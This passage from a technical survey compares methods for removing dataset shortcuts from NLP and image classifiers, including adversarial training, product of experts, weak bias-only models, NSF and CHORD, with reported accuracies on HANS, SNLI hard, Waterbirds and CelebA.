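The best overall scores, 41.17% and 42.33%, are only 1.4 and 3.5 points above ordinary training, even though both groups chose their settings on the test set. Ramakrishnan and colleagues had a larger gain with an older system, from 24.96% to 33.29%, but the adversary alone accounted for only 2.3 of those 8.3 points. In both systems in the table, the best overall score comes with a large gain on yes/no questions and a loss on "other" questions, such as those about colours and objects.

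Grand and Belinkov's gain also came with an 11-point loss on VQA v2, whereas Ramakrishnan and colleagues' method lost less than a point. Grand and Belinkov could not explain the difference. They found training unstable. Many runs with a high adversary weight failed to converge, and no setting they tried beat ordinary training on VQA-CP v2 unless they introduced the adversary gradually.

Grand and Belinkov's results on VQA-CP v1, an earlier version with stronger biases, suggest that the model inverted the bias on yes/no questions. Accuracy on these questions rose from 42.58% to 77.64% on the test set, but fell from 86.98% to 65.32% on examples held out from the training data. A model that ignores the question's usual answer should do about equally well on both sets, unless one is harder, but this model did 12 points better on the test set, where the usual answers are reversed. For questions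 beginning "Is there a", about 90% of training answers were "no", and test accuracy rose from 16.75% to 93.41%. Always answering "yes" would also score well on those questions. Grand and Belinkov attribute much of the advantage to the dataset's extreme biases, but take the score on yes/no questions as a sign that the model had partly stopped relying on them.

### The removed features may be needed for the task

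Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues argue that a hypothesis-only model may use some of the information that the full task requires, so removing that information from the encoding harms the main model. Clark and colleagues make the same point about the biases they study, which involve features that are essential to the task and that a model can't ignore.

In SNLI, "not" in the hypothesis predicts contradiction, so a classifier that can detect the word from the encoder's vector can predict the label better than chance. An encoder that defeats every possible adversary must therefore hide the word. But then the main model can't distinguish "A woman is taking money" from "A woman is not taking money", whatever the premise contains. A product of experts avoids this problem because it lets the encoder represent the word and only reduces the reward for treating it as evidence of contradiction.

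The same thing happens with questions. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that a large λ removes even the question type from the encoding, so the model no longer learns that "What color" calls for a colour. One of Grand and Belinkov's models answered "beach" when asked what animal was pictured. It also got the colour of mustard wrong, where general knowledge would have helped. On VQA-CP v1, its accuracy on questions beginning "what color is the" fell from 47.71% to 21.36%.

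### The information may still be recoverable

An adversary's failure during training doesn't prove that the encoder has removed the information. In the earlier example, one number in the vector is 1 when the hypothesis contains "not". If there are only two labels and the adversary multiplies this number by 2 to get its score for contradiction, it gives contradiction a probability of 88%. If the encoder shrinks the number to 0.1, the probability falls to 55%. But a new classifier that multiplies by 20 gets back to 88%, because the vector still shows which hypotheses contain the word.

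Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, used tweets to demonstrate the problem. They wanted to hide a tweet author's race, age or gender rather than a dataset bias, but the training method is the same. In one experiment, the main model predicted whether a tweet was positive or negative, and the adversary predicted the author's race. The race labels came from an existing dataset, whose creators had predicted them from the author's location and the words in the tweet. Elazar and Goldberg balanced the data so that guessing would give 50% accuracy.

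By the end of training, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on its vectors, using the same data. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. When the encoder was trained without an adversary, a new classifier reached 64.5%, so the method had removed only some of the information about race. In their other experiments, the new classifier was 7 to 9 points more accurate than the adversary. Judging a tweet's sentiment did not require knowing its author's race, so this should have been an easier case than removing hypothesis cues.

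Belinkov and colleagues ran the same check on InferSent. A new classifier trained on the frozen hypothesis vectors did nearly as well as a hypothesis-only model trained from scratch. Even with vectors from an encoder with random parameters, a classifier predicted 63.26% of the labels correctly, compared with 34.28% from always guessing the most common label. The cues may have survived because the encoder's input word vectors were pretrained and kept fixed. Random premises at high settings lowered the figure below the random encoder's, but accuracy on the task also fell.

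For the same reason, the adversary's score is weak evidence that the debiasing worked. Ramakrishnan and colleagues report that their question-only model scored 13.85% on the training set after adversarial training, compared with 24.84% when it used an ordinary system's encodings. They don't report training a new classifier on the debiased encodings.

### Using several adversaries

An encoder trained against one adversary might still encode the information in a form that only that adversary can't detect. Elazar and Goldberg therefore trained several adversaries from different random starting points. In the tweet experiment, using five adversaries reduced the accuracy of recovering the information from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the main model failed to learn its task.

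Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, used up to 20 hypothesis-only adversaries on SNLI. Their loss subtracts the average of the adversaries' losses,

(1 − λ) L_main − (λ/n)(L₁ + … + Lₙ).

Dividing by the number of adversaries, *n*, keeps the reversed gradient from growing as *n* rises. They also varied the length of the hypothesis vector. After training, they froze the encoder, trained 20 new linear classifiers on the vectors and recorded the best accuracy, in per cent:

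| Adversaries in training | Length 256 | Length 512 | Length 1,024 | Length 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 65 | 66 | 66 |
| 1 | 44 | 52 | 58 | 62 |
| 5 | 42 | 45 | 53 | 58 |
| 10 | 43 | 44 | 52 | 57 |
| 20 | 44 | 44 | 52 | 53 |

Bias is harder to remove from longer vectors, which need more adversaries. At InferSent's usual length of 2,048, one adversary removes very little bias, as Belinkov and colleagues also found. Over ten runs per condition, the advantage of five adversaries over one was statistically significant at every length except 256.

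However, these classifiers were linear, like the adversaries. When Stacey and colleagues trained a small non-linear network on the vectors, it recovered 66% after ten linear adversaries at length 2,048, and also after five at length 512, as much as a linear classifier recovers with no adversarial training. Non-linear adversaries reduced the figure only to 62% and 60%. Much of the information had therefore stayed in the vectors in a form that linear classifiers could not recover. This may also be why the main model's accuracy did not fall with 20 adversaries, even at the highest λ, but fell sharply with one. Stacey and colleagues argue that if a type of classifier can't recover the bias, a main model with that type of classifier can't use it either. This argument doesn't extend to main models with a more powerful classifier.

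Training with an ensemble of 20 adversaries improved accuracy on SNLI hard by a statistically significant 1.6 points over ordinary training, while the 1.1-point gain from one adversary was not significant. The ensemble thus avoids the drop in accuracy that Belinkov and colleagues saw. In a comparison with the product of experts of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, the ensemble gained less on SNLI hard, 1.7 points compared with 4.2. But on the ordinary SNLI test set, it gained 0.8 points while the product of experts lost 3.9.

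Averaged over all 13 test sets in that comparison, the ensemble gained 2.5 points, one adversary gained 1.6 and the product of experts gained 1.2. Most of the ensemble's lead comes from two datasets, FN+ (a gain of 12.2 points) and SPR (13.5 points). Both have only two labels, and the ordinary model scored below 40% on each, which is worse than random guessing. On the other 11 test sets, the ensemble gained an average of 0.6 points and the product of experts 0.5.

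## What can be done when the bias is not known in advance?

Researchers cannot build a bias-only model by hand for a shortcut they cannot describe. Instead, they train a classifier on the ordinary input but limit its training data or its number of parameters, or use a loss function that favours easy examples. They assume that a network learns a shortcut sooner, or with less capacity, than it learns the task. The limited classifier should therefore rely mainly on the shortcut, so it can serve as the bias-only model in a product of experts, reweighting or confidence regularization.

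### Evidence that shortcuts come first

Nam and colleagues tested the assumption on the ten-colour version of Colored MNIST by swapping the task and the shortcut. A network trained to identify the digit scored 50.34% on test images where colour carries no information, compared with 96.41% after training on unbiased data. A network trained to identify the colour, with the digit as the possible shortcut, scored 99.97%. Digit and colour are equally correlated in both tasks, so the correlation alone doesn't determine whether a network uses a shortcut. The network relied on colour both times, presumably because colour is easier to learn. In the digit task, the loss on bias-aligned images quickly fell to almost zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting images rose at first and fell later.

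The same asymmetry appears in medical images. In *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022), a network trained to detect pneumonia quickly learned to recognize an X-ray's source, but a network trained to recognize the source showed almost no sign of using pneumonia as a cue.

Utama and colleagues took 30% of the MNLI training examples and added to each hypothesis sentence a number that stood for a label. The number matched the true label in 60% to 90% of those examples, depending on the experiment. Early in training, BERT got nearly every test example right when the number was correct and almost none when it was wrong.

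Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition for this behaviour in a simplified model of a wide network with two labels. Let α be the share of training examples that are bias-aligned, and let β_s and β_c be the strengths of the shortcut and the task feature in the input. The shortcut dominates early training if

β_s (2α − 1) > β_c.

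During that period, the expected loss is below 0.69 (the loss from a coin flip) on bias-aligned examples and above it on bias-conflicting ones. To meet the condition, the shortcut has to be only 1.1 times as strong as the task feature if 95% of the examples are bias-aligned, but five times as strong if 60% are. The condition does not determine whether a network learns a weaker shortcut later in training, and a method that relies on early errors would miss such a shortcut.

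### Four weak models for text

Utama and colleagues train a copy of the main model on a small random sample and then apply it to the rest of the training data. With the planted numbers, one pass over 5,000 examples produced a model that followed the number but usually gave its answer a probability of only about 0.4. Three passes over 2,000 examples produced a much more confident model, which got 98% of test examples right when the number was correct and 8% when it was wrong. Utama and colleagues also used 2,000 examples and three passes on the real MNLI data, and 500 examples and four passes on Quora Question Pairs (QQP).

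Utama and colleagues look for a model with 60% to 70% accuracy that gives more than 90% of its answers a probability above 0.9. On a task with three labels, such a model has an average confidence of at least 84%, so it is overconfident by at least 14 points. They want this overconfidence because it separates the examples the model can solve from the others more sharply, but it conflicts with the calibration argument of Xiong and colleagues.

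A weak model of this kind also tends to pick up several shortcuts at once, which leaves the main model with fewer examples to learn from. Utama and colleagues therefore add annealing, which restores some of the easy examples' weight. They raise the bias-only probabilities to a power that falls from 1 to 0.8 during training, then rescale them to sum to 1. If the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each, the example's weight under reweighting rises from 0.02 to 0.05. Annealing raised MNLI accuracy by about a point with both reweighting and the product of experts. When the power fell all the way to 0 on QQP, PAWS scores returned to the level of ordinary training. BERT can evidently still learn the shortcut late in training if the easy examples regain their full weight.

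Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, limit the size of the network instead. Their bias-only model is a TinyBERT with 4 million parameters, compared with 110 million in the main model. It is trained on all the data and reaches 67% on MNLI. They examined 1,000 training examples on which it was confidently wrong. In 46% it predicted "contradiction", and nearly all of these hypotheses contained a negation. In 51% it predicted "entailment", mostly for pairs with at least five words in common. These are the two best-known MNLI shortcuts, and TinyBERT learned both without any guidance. They also noticed that it seemed to associate words like "dull" and "boring" with contradiction. Their final method adds the ordinary loss, with a weight of 0.3, to the product-of-experts loss.

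In *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) attach the bias-only model to the shallow layers of the main model and train both together, so they need no separate network.

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, object to the softmax in these weak models. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, a low probability for one label raises the others. A neutral pair with no negation and little word overlap can get a confident "neutral" just because nothing points to the other two labels, and the method then wrongly treats it as solved by a shortcut. Jeon and colleagues replace the softmax with one yes-or-no classifier per label, which they call a bias expert:

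1. A TinyBERT trains in the ordinary way. Its probability for an example's correct label is *q*.
2. The contradiction expert learns to tell contradictions from everything else. Each contradiction has the weight *q*^α and every other example (1 − *q*)^α, so the expert concentrates on easy contradictions and on hard examples of the other labels. With α = 0.2, a contradiction has a weight of 0.98 if *q* is 0.9 and 0.63 if *q* is 0.1. The other labels' experts train in the same way.
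3. A softmax over the experts' outputs gives the bias-only probabilities for a product of experts.

On HANS, the yes-or-no classifiers alone raised accuracy from 67.9% to 70.0%, the weights alone to 68.5%, and the two together to 72.6%.

### Gains beside those of known-bias methods

The table shows accuracy with BERT as the main model. Most of the figures come from the comparison by Jeon and colleagues. The small-subset results include annealing.

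| Training | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 62.4 | 85.6 | 63.1 | 91.0 | 33.5 |
| Known bias, reweighting | 83.5 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 66.5 | – | – |
| Known bias, product of experts | 82.9 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 66.2 | – | – |
| Small subset, reweighting | 82.3 | 69.7 | 87.1 | 65.5 | 85.2 | 57.4 |
| Small subset, product of experts | 81.9 | 66.8 | 85.9 | 65.8 | 86.1 | 56.3 |
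| Small network, product of experts | 83.3 | 67.9 | 84.8 | 65.7 | 88.0 | 46.4 |
| Shallow layers | 83.2 | 71.2 | – | – | 90.2 | 46.5 |
| Bias experts | 82.7 | 72.6 | 85.6 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 58.1 |

On HANS, the methods that don't require knowing the bias in advance do about as well as those that do, and the last two do better. The bias experts score only 1.4 points higher than the shallow-layer method, which is a small difference for HANS. Sanh and colleagues found standard deviations of 6 to 8 points on each half of that test set over six runs of their own method.

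The FEVER-Symmetric column understates the known-bias methods' gains. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues reached 66.2% with the product of experts from a baseline of 56.5%, so their gain was almost 10 points rather than the apparent 3. The two baselines probably come from different releases of the test set. Sanh and colleagues had a similar baseline of 55.1%, and the small network raised the score to 60.0% with the pure product and to 57.9% with the ordinary loss added.

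Some of the gain on PAWS comes from answering "not a paraphrase" more often. Without annealing, reweighting with the small-subset model raised F1 on the non-paraphrases from 17.6 to 69.9, compared with 51.2 for reweighting with a known word-overlap bias. But F1 on the paraphrases in PAWS fell from 48.7 to 43.7, and F1 on those in QQP fell from 87.9 to 75.7.

A weak model can find one shortcut and miss another, as two other tests show. With the pure product, the method of Sanh and colleagues raised accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS from 26.7% to 56.4%. On the hard subset of MNLI, which targets cues in the hypothesis, it scored 76.5%, compared with 77.0% for ordinary training, whereas a product of experts with a hypothesis-only model had gained 1.7 points there. On Adversarial SQuAD, the pure product raised the AddSent score by only 0.9 points and lowered the score on ordinary SQuAD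 by 5.6. With the ordinary loss added, the AddSent score rose by 2.8 points and the ordinary SQuAD score fell by 2.2. Clark and colleagues gained 4.6 points on AddSent from a plain product that used their tailored TF-IDF model, though with a different main model.

Even with bias experts, BERT's accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs depends heavily on how the hypothesis overlaps with the premise. It was 83.7% when the hypothesis rearranged the premise's words, but only 45.2% when it repeated a complete phrase or clause and 26.4% when it repeated any other unbroken stretch. BERT still misclassifies most pairs of the last two kinds as entailment.

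### Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice

Research on images developed its own versions of the idea. In Learning from Failure, Nam and colleagues train the bias-only model and the main model side by side. The bias-only model uses generalized cross-entropy,

(1 − pᵏ) / k,

where *p* is its probability for the correct label and *k* is a setting between 0 and 1. This loss multiplies the ordinary gradient by pᵏ. With k = 0.7, an example that the model already gets right with a probability of 0.9 keeps 93% of its gradient, and one with a probability of 0.1 keeps 20%. The bias-only model therefore keeps practising what it learned first and largely ignores its failures.

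The main model trains on ordinary cross-entropy, with each example weighted by its relative difficulty,

L_B / (L_B + L_M),

where L_B is the bias-only model's loss on the example and L_M the main model's. Suppose the main model gives the correct label a probability of 0.5. If the bias-only model gives it 0.95, the weight is 0.07. If the bias-only model gives it 0.05, the weight is 0.81. *Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias* (2023) keeps the same assumption, as its title indicates, but proposes a different way of setting the weights.

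With 95% of the Colored MNIST training images bias-aligned, the method raised accuracy on the unbiased test set from 77.63% to 85.39%, and with 99.5% bias-aligned, from 35.34% to 63.39%. Group DRO, which minimizes the loss on the worst group and requires a colour label for every training image, reached 84.50% and 59.67% respectively.

Since one test image in ten is bias-aligned, these scores and those on the bias-conflicting images imply that the main model got about 62% of the bias-aligned images right in the 99.5% case. It got 63% of the bias-conflicting images right, so these results show no sign that it inverted the bias. Its accuracy is still far below the 96% that a network trained on unbiased data reaches, probably in large part because only about 300 of the 60,000 training images are bias-conflicting.

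Learning from Failure is less dependable on photographs. Jeon and colleagues report that it scored 48.2% on BAR, where the background is a clue to the action a person is performing, compared with 35.3% for ordinary training. On NICO, another image set with shifted backgrounds, it scored 40.2%, below the 42.6% for ordinary training. Jeon and colleagues reached 64.2% on BAR and 54.1% on NICO by adding bias experts to a method that uses a committee of biased models.

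*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains two classifiers in sequence. The first is trained in the ordinary way, with enough regularization to keep it from memorizing the data. The second is trained with extra weight on the examples the first misclassified. This avoids the special loss and the side-by-side training, which the paper describes as unstable. On CelebA, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 47.2% to 81.1%.

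### Errors that have nothing to do with a shortcut

A weak model also misclassifies examples that are hard, rare or mislabelled. TinyBERT gets about a third of MNLI wrong, but counterexamples to the known shortcuts are rare, so most of its errors probably come from pairs that are too hard for a small network. Its most confident errors did follow the known shortcuts, and a product of experts gives those the most influence. But a method that treats all errors alike gives extra weight to the hard examples too.

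The weak model also learns some of the task. Utama and colleagues trained ten models on small subsets of the data and tested them on MNLI examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. Nine got 48% to 50% of these right, well above the 33% expected from guessing. The tenth never did better than guessing. Utama and colleagues recommend discarding such a model and training another on a new sample.

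Mislabelled examples become a bigger problem as the shortcut becomes more reliable. Suppose that 95% of 10,000 training images with two labels are bias-aligned, 2% have the wrong label, and the first classifier follows only the shortcut. Its predictions differ from the labels on 490 correctly labelled bias-conflicting images and 190 mislabelled ones, so 28% of the images that the second classifier emphasizes have the wrong label. If 99.5% are bias-aligned, the counts are 49 and 199, and the share rises to 80%.

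Generalized cross-entropy does not solve this. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* explains that it was designed for noisy labels, because a model trained with it fits the easy, clean examples first and memorizes the mislabelled ones slowly. The bias-only model therefore has a high loss on mislabelled images, just as it does on bias-conflicting ones. Weighting by relative difficulty reduces the damage a little. If both models give a wrong label a probability of 0.05, the weight is 0.5 instead of 0.81. But once the main model starts to memorize the wrong label, its loss falls and the weight rises towards 1.

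A more basic problem arises when the task itself is the easiest thing to learn. In the swapped version of Colored MNIST, where the network has to name the colour, a weak model would solve the task by learning colour. Training would then do little to make the main model learn colour, although colour is the right answer. The training data contains nothing the method could use to distinguish this legitimate easy feature from a bias.

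### How weak should the model be?

Choosing the sample size, network size or training time still requires knowledge of the bias. Sanh and colleagues tried BERT models with 4.4 to 41.4 million parameters as the bias-only model. Up to a point, larger ones raised accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs and lowered it on MNLI. With the largest, the main model learned to answer against the evidence, getting 97% of the non-entailed pairs right but only 3% of the entailed ones, and 28% of MNLI. A user would notice this collapse from the MNLI score alone. But choosing between a small and a slightly larger bias-only model means weighing the gain in HANS accuracy against the loss in MNLI accuracy, and nobody can measure that gain without a challenge set.

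Utama and colleagues avoid using the challenge sets by requiring the small-subset model to have 60% to 70% accuracy and high confidence on every dataset. This rule is based on the assumption that shortcuts solve about that share of a dataset. In QQP, however, word overlap alone correctly labels almost 80% of the training pairs, so a model with 60% to 70% accuracy can't be making full use of that shortcut. Jeon and colleagues set α to 0.2 for MNLI, 0.01 for FEVER and 0.3 for QQP. They acknowledge that most out-of-distribution sets have no validation data for such choices, and leave it to future work to find a method that doesn't leak information about the bias.

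The image methods often use information about the bias openly. In the comparison by Fazla and Hashemi, both Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice rely on a validation set with group labels. Someone has therefore marked the background or the gender in each validation image, so the bias is known in advance and only the training set lacks group labels.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Some recent methods dispense with the bias-only model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, look for the shortcut in the feature vectors of an ordinary classifier. Their method, NSF (Neutralizing Spurious Features), works in four steps:

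1. It averages the feature vectors of each class to get the class's centre.
2. It splits each class into examples that lie closest to their own centre and examples that lie closer to another class's. A waterbird on land, for example, may lie closer to the centre of the landbirds.
3. It averages the two parts of each class with equal weight, which gives a centre that the majority background no longer dominates. It then learns to rescale the features so that all examples of the class move towards this centre.
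4. It retrains only the final layer of the classifier, on equal numbers of examples from the two parts.

In *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers argue that the split in a single feature space is noisy. They note that errors and losses also mix the effect of a shortcut with the effects of label noise and ordinary difficulty. Their method, CHORD, takes additional splits from other pretrained networks (six for most image tasks). It tests each split in the main model's feature space by rescaling the features to remove the difference between the two parts. An example counts as bias-conflicting only if it is closer to the wrong class before the rescaling and to its own class afterwards. The final layer then trains more often on examples that count as bias-conflicting under several splits.

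On CelebA, CHORD reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.06%, compared with 84.27% when it used only the main model's features. Replacing all six additional splits with random ones of the same size lowered the accuracy to 75.28%, so the other networks contribute information.

Fazla and Hashemi still train a bias-only model, but use it to select data. After each pass over the data, they give more weight to the examples with the lowest loss, much as generalized cross-entropy does. They train a second model with the bias-only model in a product of experts. They record each example's average loss over training under both models, which takes little compute and serves as a proxy for how much a network has to memorize the example. They then select examples that are hard for the bias-only model and fill the remaining places with examples that are easy for it. Finally, they train an ordinary classifier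 on this selection, which contains only 10% of the data.

The table shows worst-group accuracy. MNLI examples are grouped by their label and whether they contain a negation. CivilComments is a set of online comments labelled toxic or not, grouped by the identities they mention.

| Method | Bias-only model | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | None | 72.6 | 47.2 | 68.1 | 57.1 |
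| Learning from Failure | Yes | Validation | 75.2 | – | – | – |
| Just Train Twice | Yes | Validation | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Fazla and Hashemi | Yes, to select data | None | 91.9 | – | – | – |
| NSF | No | None | 91.1 | 84.3 | 73.1 | 79.5 |
| CHORD | No | None | 93.1 | 89.1 | 75.3 | 80.5 |
| Group DRO | No | Training and validation | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

CHORD matches or beats group DRO on three of the four datasets without group labels. However, NSF and CHORD both use the validation split for debiasing, which ordinary training does not use. The baselines also differ. Fazla and Hashemi balanced the classes in ordinary training and got 81.2% on Waterbirds, so their method's gain is 11 points rather than 19. A random selection of equal size scored 62.2%. Their method does nearly as well as a selection that used group labels to balance the groups, which scored 92.7%. On their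 version of Colored MNIST, their method raised worst-group accuracy from 56.6% to 83.4%.

The gains come with lower average accuracy. With CHORD, average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 90.8% on CelebA and from 89.8% to 81.6% on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays. Worst-group accuracy on CheXpert rose from 31.2% to 71.4%.

NSF and CHORD assume that the shortcut is strong, though not that it is learned first. In the theory behind NSF, the split separates the groups only if B²(2ρ − 1) > 1, where ρ is the share of bias-aligned examples and B is the strength of the shortcut relative to the task feature. Fazla and Hashemi derived the same inequality for early training, with β_s/β_c in place of B². A weaker shortcut moves no example closer to the wrong class, so NSF has nothing to correct. CHORD has the same limitation because it only considers examples that are closer to the wrong class in the main model's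 features, regardless of the other networks' outputs.

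## Do the gains carry over to test sets that do not target the bias?

The gains mostly do not carry over. Debiasing BERT against word overlap usually adds 4 to 8 points on HANS, but on inference datasets not designed to expose a particular bias, the average change is usually within 1.5 points in either direction.

Changes in performance should be reported separately for test sets that target the bias in question, sets that target other biases, and ordinary data for the same task from another source. Research on large language models makes a similar division. For example, *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) uses HANS and PAWS as challenge sets, and SNLI and the paraphrase dataset MRPC as "transfer" sets.

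### Effects on other biases

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, trained BERT on MNLI and debiased it against three biases, one at a time. For word overlap, they used the bias-only model of Clark and colleagues. For cues in the hypothesis, they trained a hypothesis-only RoBERTa (a successor to BERT), which labelled 60.4% of MNLI correctly. For sentence length, they trained a classifier on the lengths of the two sentences. It labelled 41.3% correctly, 6.1 points more than always guessing the most common label.

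They tested the debiased models on seven challenge sets. Three of these are HANS, SNLI hard, and about 370 MNLI pairs whose label is the opposite of what a pattern in the hypothesis indicates. The other four work as follows:

- **Misleading words:** about 650 pairs on which a classifier that uses only single words and word pairs is strongly misled.
- **Synonyms and antonyms:** pairs that differ in only a few words, so the label depends on what those words mean.
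- **Swapped sentences:** MNLI pairs with premise and hypothesis exchanged. A contradiction stays a contradiction, and an entailed pair can't become one.
- **Length mismatch:** MNLI pairs padded with irrelevant text such as "and true is true".

The general average in the table covers four datasets that don't target a bias: RTE, SICK, SciTail and the diagnostic set of GLUE, a collection of language tasks. RW stands for reweighting and PoE for product of experts.

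| Test set | Ordinary | Overlap, RW | Overlap, PoE | Hypothesis, RW | Hypothesis, PoE | Length, RW | Length, PoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 63.8 | 69.2 | 71.0 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 56.9 | 59.5 |
| SNLI hard | 72.2 | 70.9 | 71.4 | 72.6 | 71.8 | 72.6 | 72.3 |
| Hypothesis patterns | 73.9 | 70.6 | 70.1 | 74.7 | 73.0 | 75.2 | 73.3 |
| Misleading words | 65.4 | 64.8 | 64.2 | 67.1 | 68.9 | 64.9 | 66.9 |
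| Synonyms and antonyms | 85.6 | 87.0 | 87.8 | 86.0 | 85.0 | 85.7 | 85.5 |
| Swapped sentences | 82.6 | 81.8 | 81.7 | 82.0 | 82.3 | 81.3 | 83.7 |
| Length mismatch | 82.2 | 82.3 | 81.7 | 81.6 | 81.1 | 82.6 | 82.7 |
| General average | 58.0 | 56.8 | 56.6 | 57.5 | 56.7 | 57.9 | 57.5 |
| MNLI | 83.5 | 84.2 | 82.8 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 80.3 | 80.9 |

The product of experts against word overlap gained 7.2 points on HANS and 2.2 on the synonym and antonym set. The second gain makes sense because contradictory pairs in that set also share most of their words. Scores on all the other challenge sets fell. The largest loss was 3.8 points on the hypothesis patterns, or about 14 pairs.

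Debiasing against the hypothesis did little on the test sets that target that bias. Liu and colleagues conclude that each bias-specific method improves the matching challenge sets, but the product of experts scored below the ordinary model on both hypothesis sets. Its clearest gain, 3.5 points, came on the misleading-words set. That set partly overlaps with the target, because the classifier used to select its pairs also relied on single words in the hypothesis.

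The results for sentence length are the hardest to explain. A bias-only model with 41.3% accuracy on three labels should rarely be confident, so reweighting should give most examples similar weights and work much like ordinary training. Yet reweighting lowered accuracy by 6.9 points on HANS and 3.2 points on MNLI. Something other than the removal of the length cue may have caused part of these drops. The scores are medians of three runs, reported without standard deviations, so small differences in the table are weak evidence.

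Liu and colleagues also trained ten ordinary models, from InferSent to a large RoBERTa, three times each and correlated their accuracies on every pair of challenge sets. HANS correlated most with misleading words and swapped sentences, and its correlation with synonyms and antonyms was low. Yet debiasing against word overlap slightly lowered accuracy on the two sets that correlated most with HANS and raised it on synonyms and antonyms. Correlations across such different models probably reflect mostly general ability, so they do not reliably predict the effect of removing one shortcut from a model.

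Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues ran a smaller cross-bias test. Debiasing BERT against hypothesis cues lowered its HANS accuracy by 1.5 points with a product of experts and by 1.2 with debiased focal loss. Both drops are smaller than the standard deviation of 1.9 points over four ordinary runs. Debiasing against the shortcuts in HANS raised accuracy on the hard part of MNLI by 0.4 and 0.1 points, respectively. They attribute this slight gain to the strength of the bias-only model for HANS, which also uses similarity features from BERT.

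Other bias-only models that can't detect word overlap have had much larger effects on HANS. The hypothesis-only model of He and colleagues greatly improved results on the non-entailed pairs, while the negation model of Zhao and colleagues lowered overall accuracy by 3 points. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used a product of experts with a bias-only model built from the ten single words most strongly associated with a label. BERT trained this way scored 60.5% on HANS, compared with an average of 52.4% with ordinary training. On non-entailed pairs that rearrange the premise's words, it scored 40.1%, compared with 9.5% with ordinary training.

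The single-word result comes from one run, and scores on those pairs vary greatly between runs. Still, like the result of He and colleagues, it suggests that a gain on HANS is weak evidence that a method has removed the shortcut it targets.

### Removing several biases at once

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both extend the product of experts by adding a term for each bias-only model:

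p̂ = softmax(log p + log b₁ + log b₂ + … ).

The formula works if the labels are equally frequent and the biases are independent given the label. If two bias-only models respond to the same cue, the formula counts the evidence twice. Suppose each model gives three classes probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the cue is right in 80% of examples. Their normalized product gives the first class a probability of 0.97. To bring that back to 0.8, the main model has to give the first class 0.06 and the others 0.47 each, so it learns to treat the cue as evidence against the first class.

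The weighting methods also differ in how they combine biases. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues average the bias-only probabilities before applying focal loss, whereas Liu and colleagues multiply the weights from reweighting. If one bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.3, the average is 0.6 and the focal loss weight is 0.16 at γ = 2. Multiplying the reweighting weights gives 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. With multiplied weights, an example keeps most of its influence only if every bias-only model gives the correct label a low probability.

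Liu and colleagues also tried an ensemble. They trained three main models with reweighting, one for each bias, and combined their predictions at test time. In the table's hypothesis column, the results from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues are accuracy on the hard part of MNLI, and those from Liu and colleagues are accuracy on SNLI hard.

| Study and method | Biases removed | HANS | Hypothesis | MNLI | General average |
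|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, ordinary | None | 61.9 | 77.6 | 84.5 | – |
| Joint product of experts | 2 | 68.0 | 78.6 | 84.4 | – |
| Joint focal loss | 2 | 69.1 | 78.4 | 84.5 | – |
| Liu and colleagues, ordinary | None | 63.8 | 72.2 | 83.5 | 58.0 |
| Joint product of experts | 3 | 61.5 | 71.3 | 81.2 | 55.9 |
| Multiplied weights | 3 | 54.6 | 71.9 | 84.0 | 57.1 |
| Ensemble of three debiased models | 3 | 72.5 | 72.6 | 84.5 | 58.1 |

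When a joint product of experts targeted two biases, it gained 1.1 points on the hard part of MNLI, compared with 1.7 for hypothesis debiasing alone. It also gained 6.2 points on HANS, compared with 4.4 when the shortcuts in HANS were the only target. When Liu and colleagues applied the same formula to three biases, accuracy on HANS fell by 2.3 points. The third bias was sentence length, and debiasing against length alone had lowered accuracy on both HANS and MNLI. Length may also explain the joint result, but Liu and colleagues did not test the other two biases without it.

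The joint model kept some of the single-bias gains. It scored 68.9% on misleading words, the same as the hypothesis-debiased model, and 88.4% on synonyms and antonyms, slightly more than the overlap-debiased model. Its failure on HANS therefore doesn't mean that debiasing had no effect.

The ensemble has the best HANS score in the table and is the only one of Liu and colleagues' combinations that didn't lower the general average. But combining several models often raises accuracy even without debiasing, and Liu and colleagues don't report an ensemble of three ordinary BERT models. When they combined large undebiased models trained on more data, the change in HANS accuracy ranged from −2.1 to +0.5 points, so ensembling alone may not explain the 8.7-point gain. The ensemble also needs three main models at test time, while the other methods need only one.

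Ravuru and Srivastava take a different approach and give a single bias-only model all the features at once. To find the features, they follow four steps:

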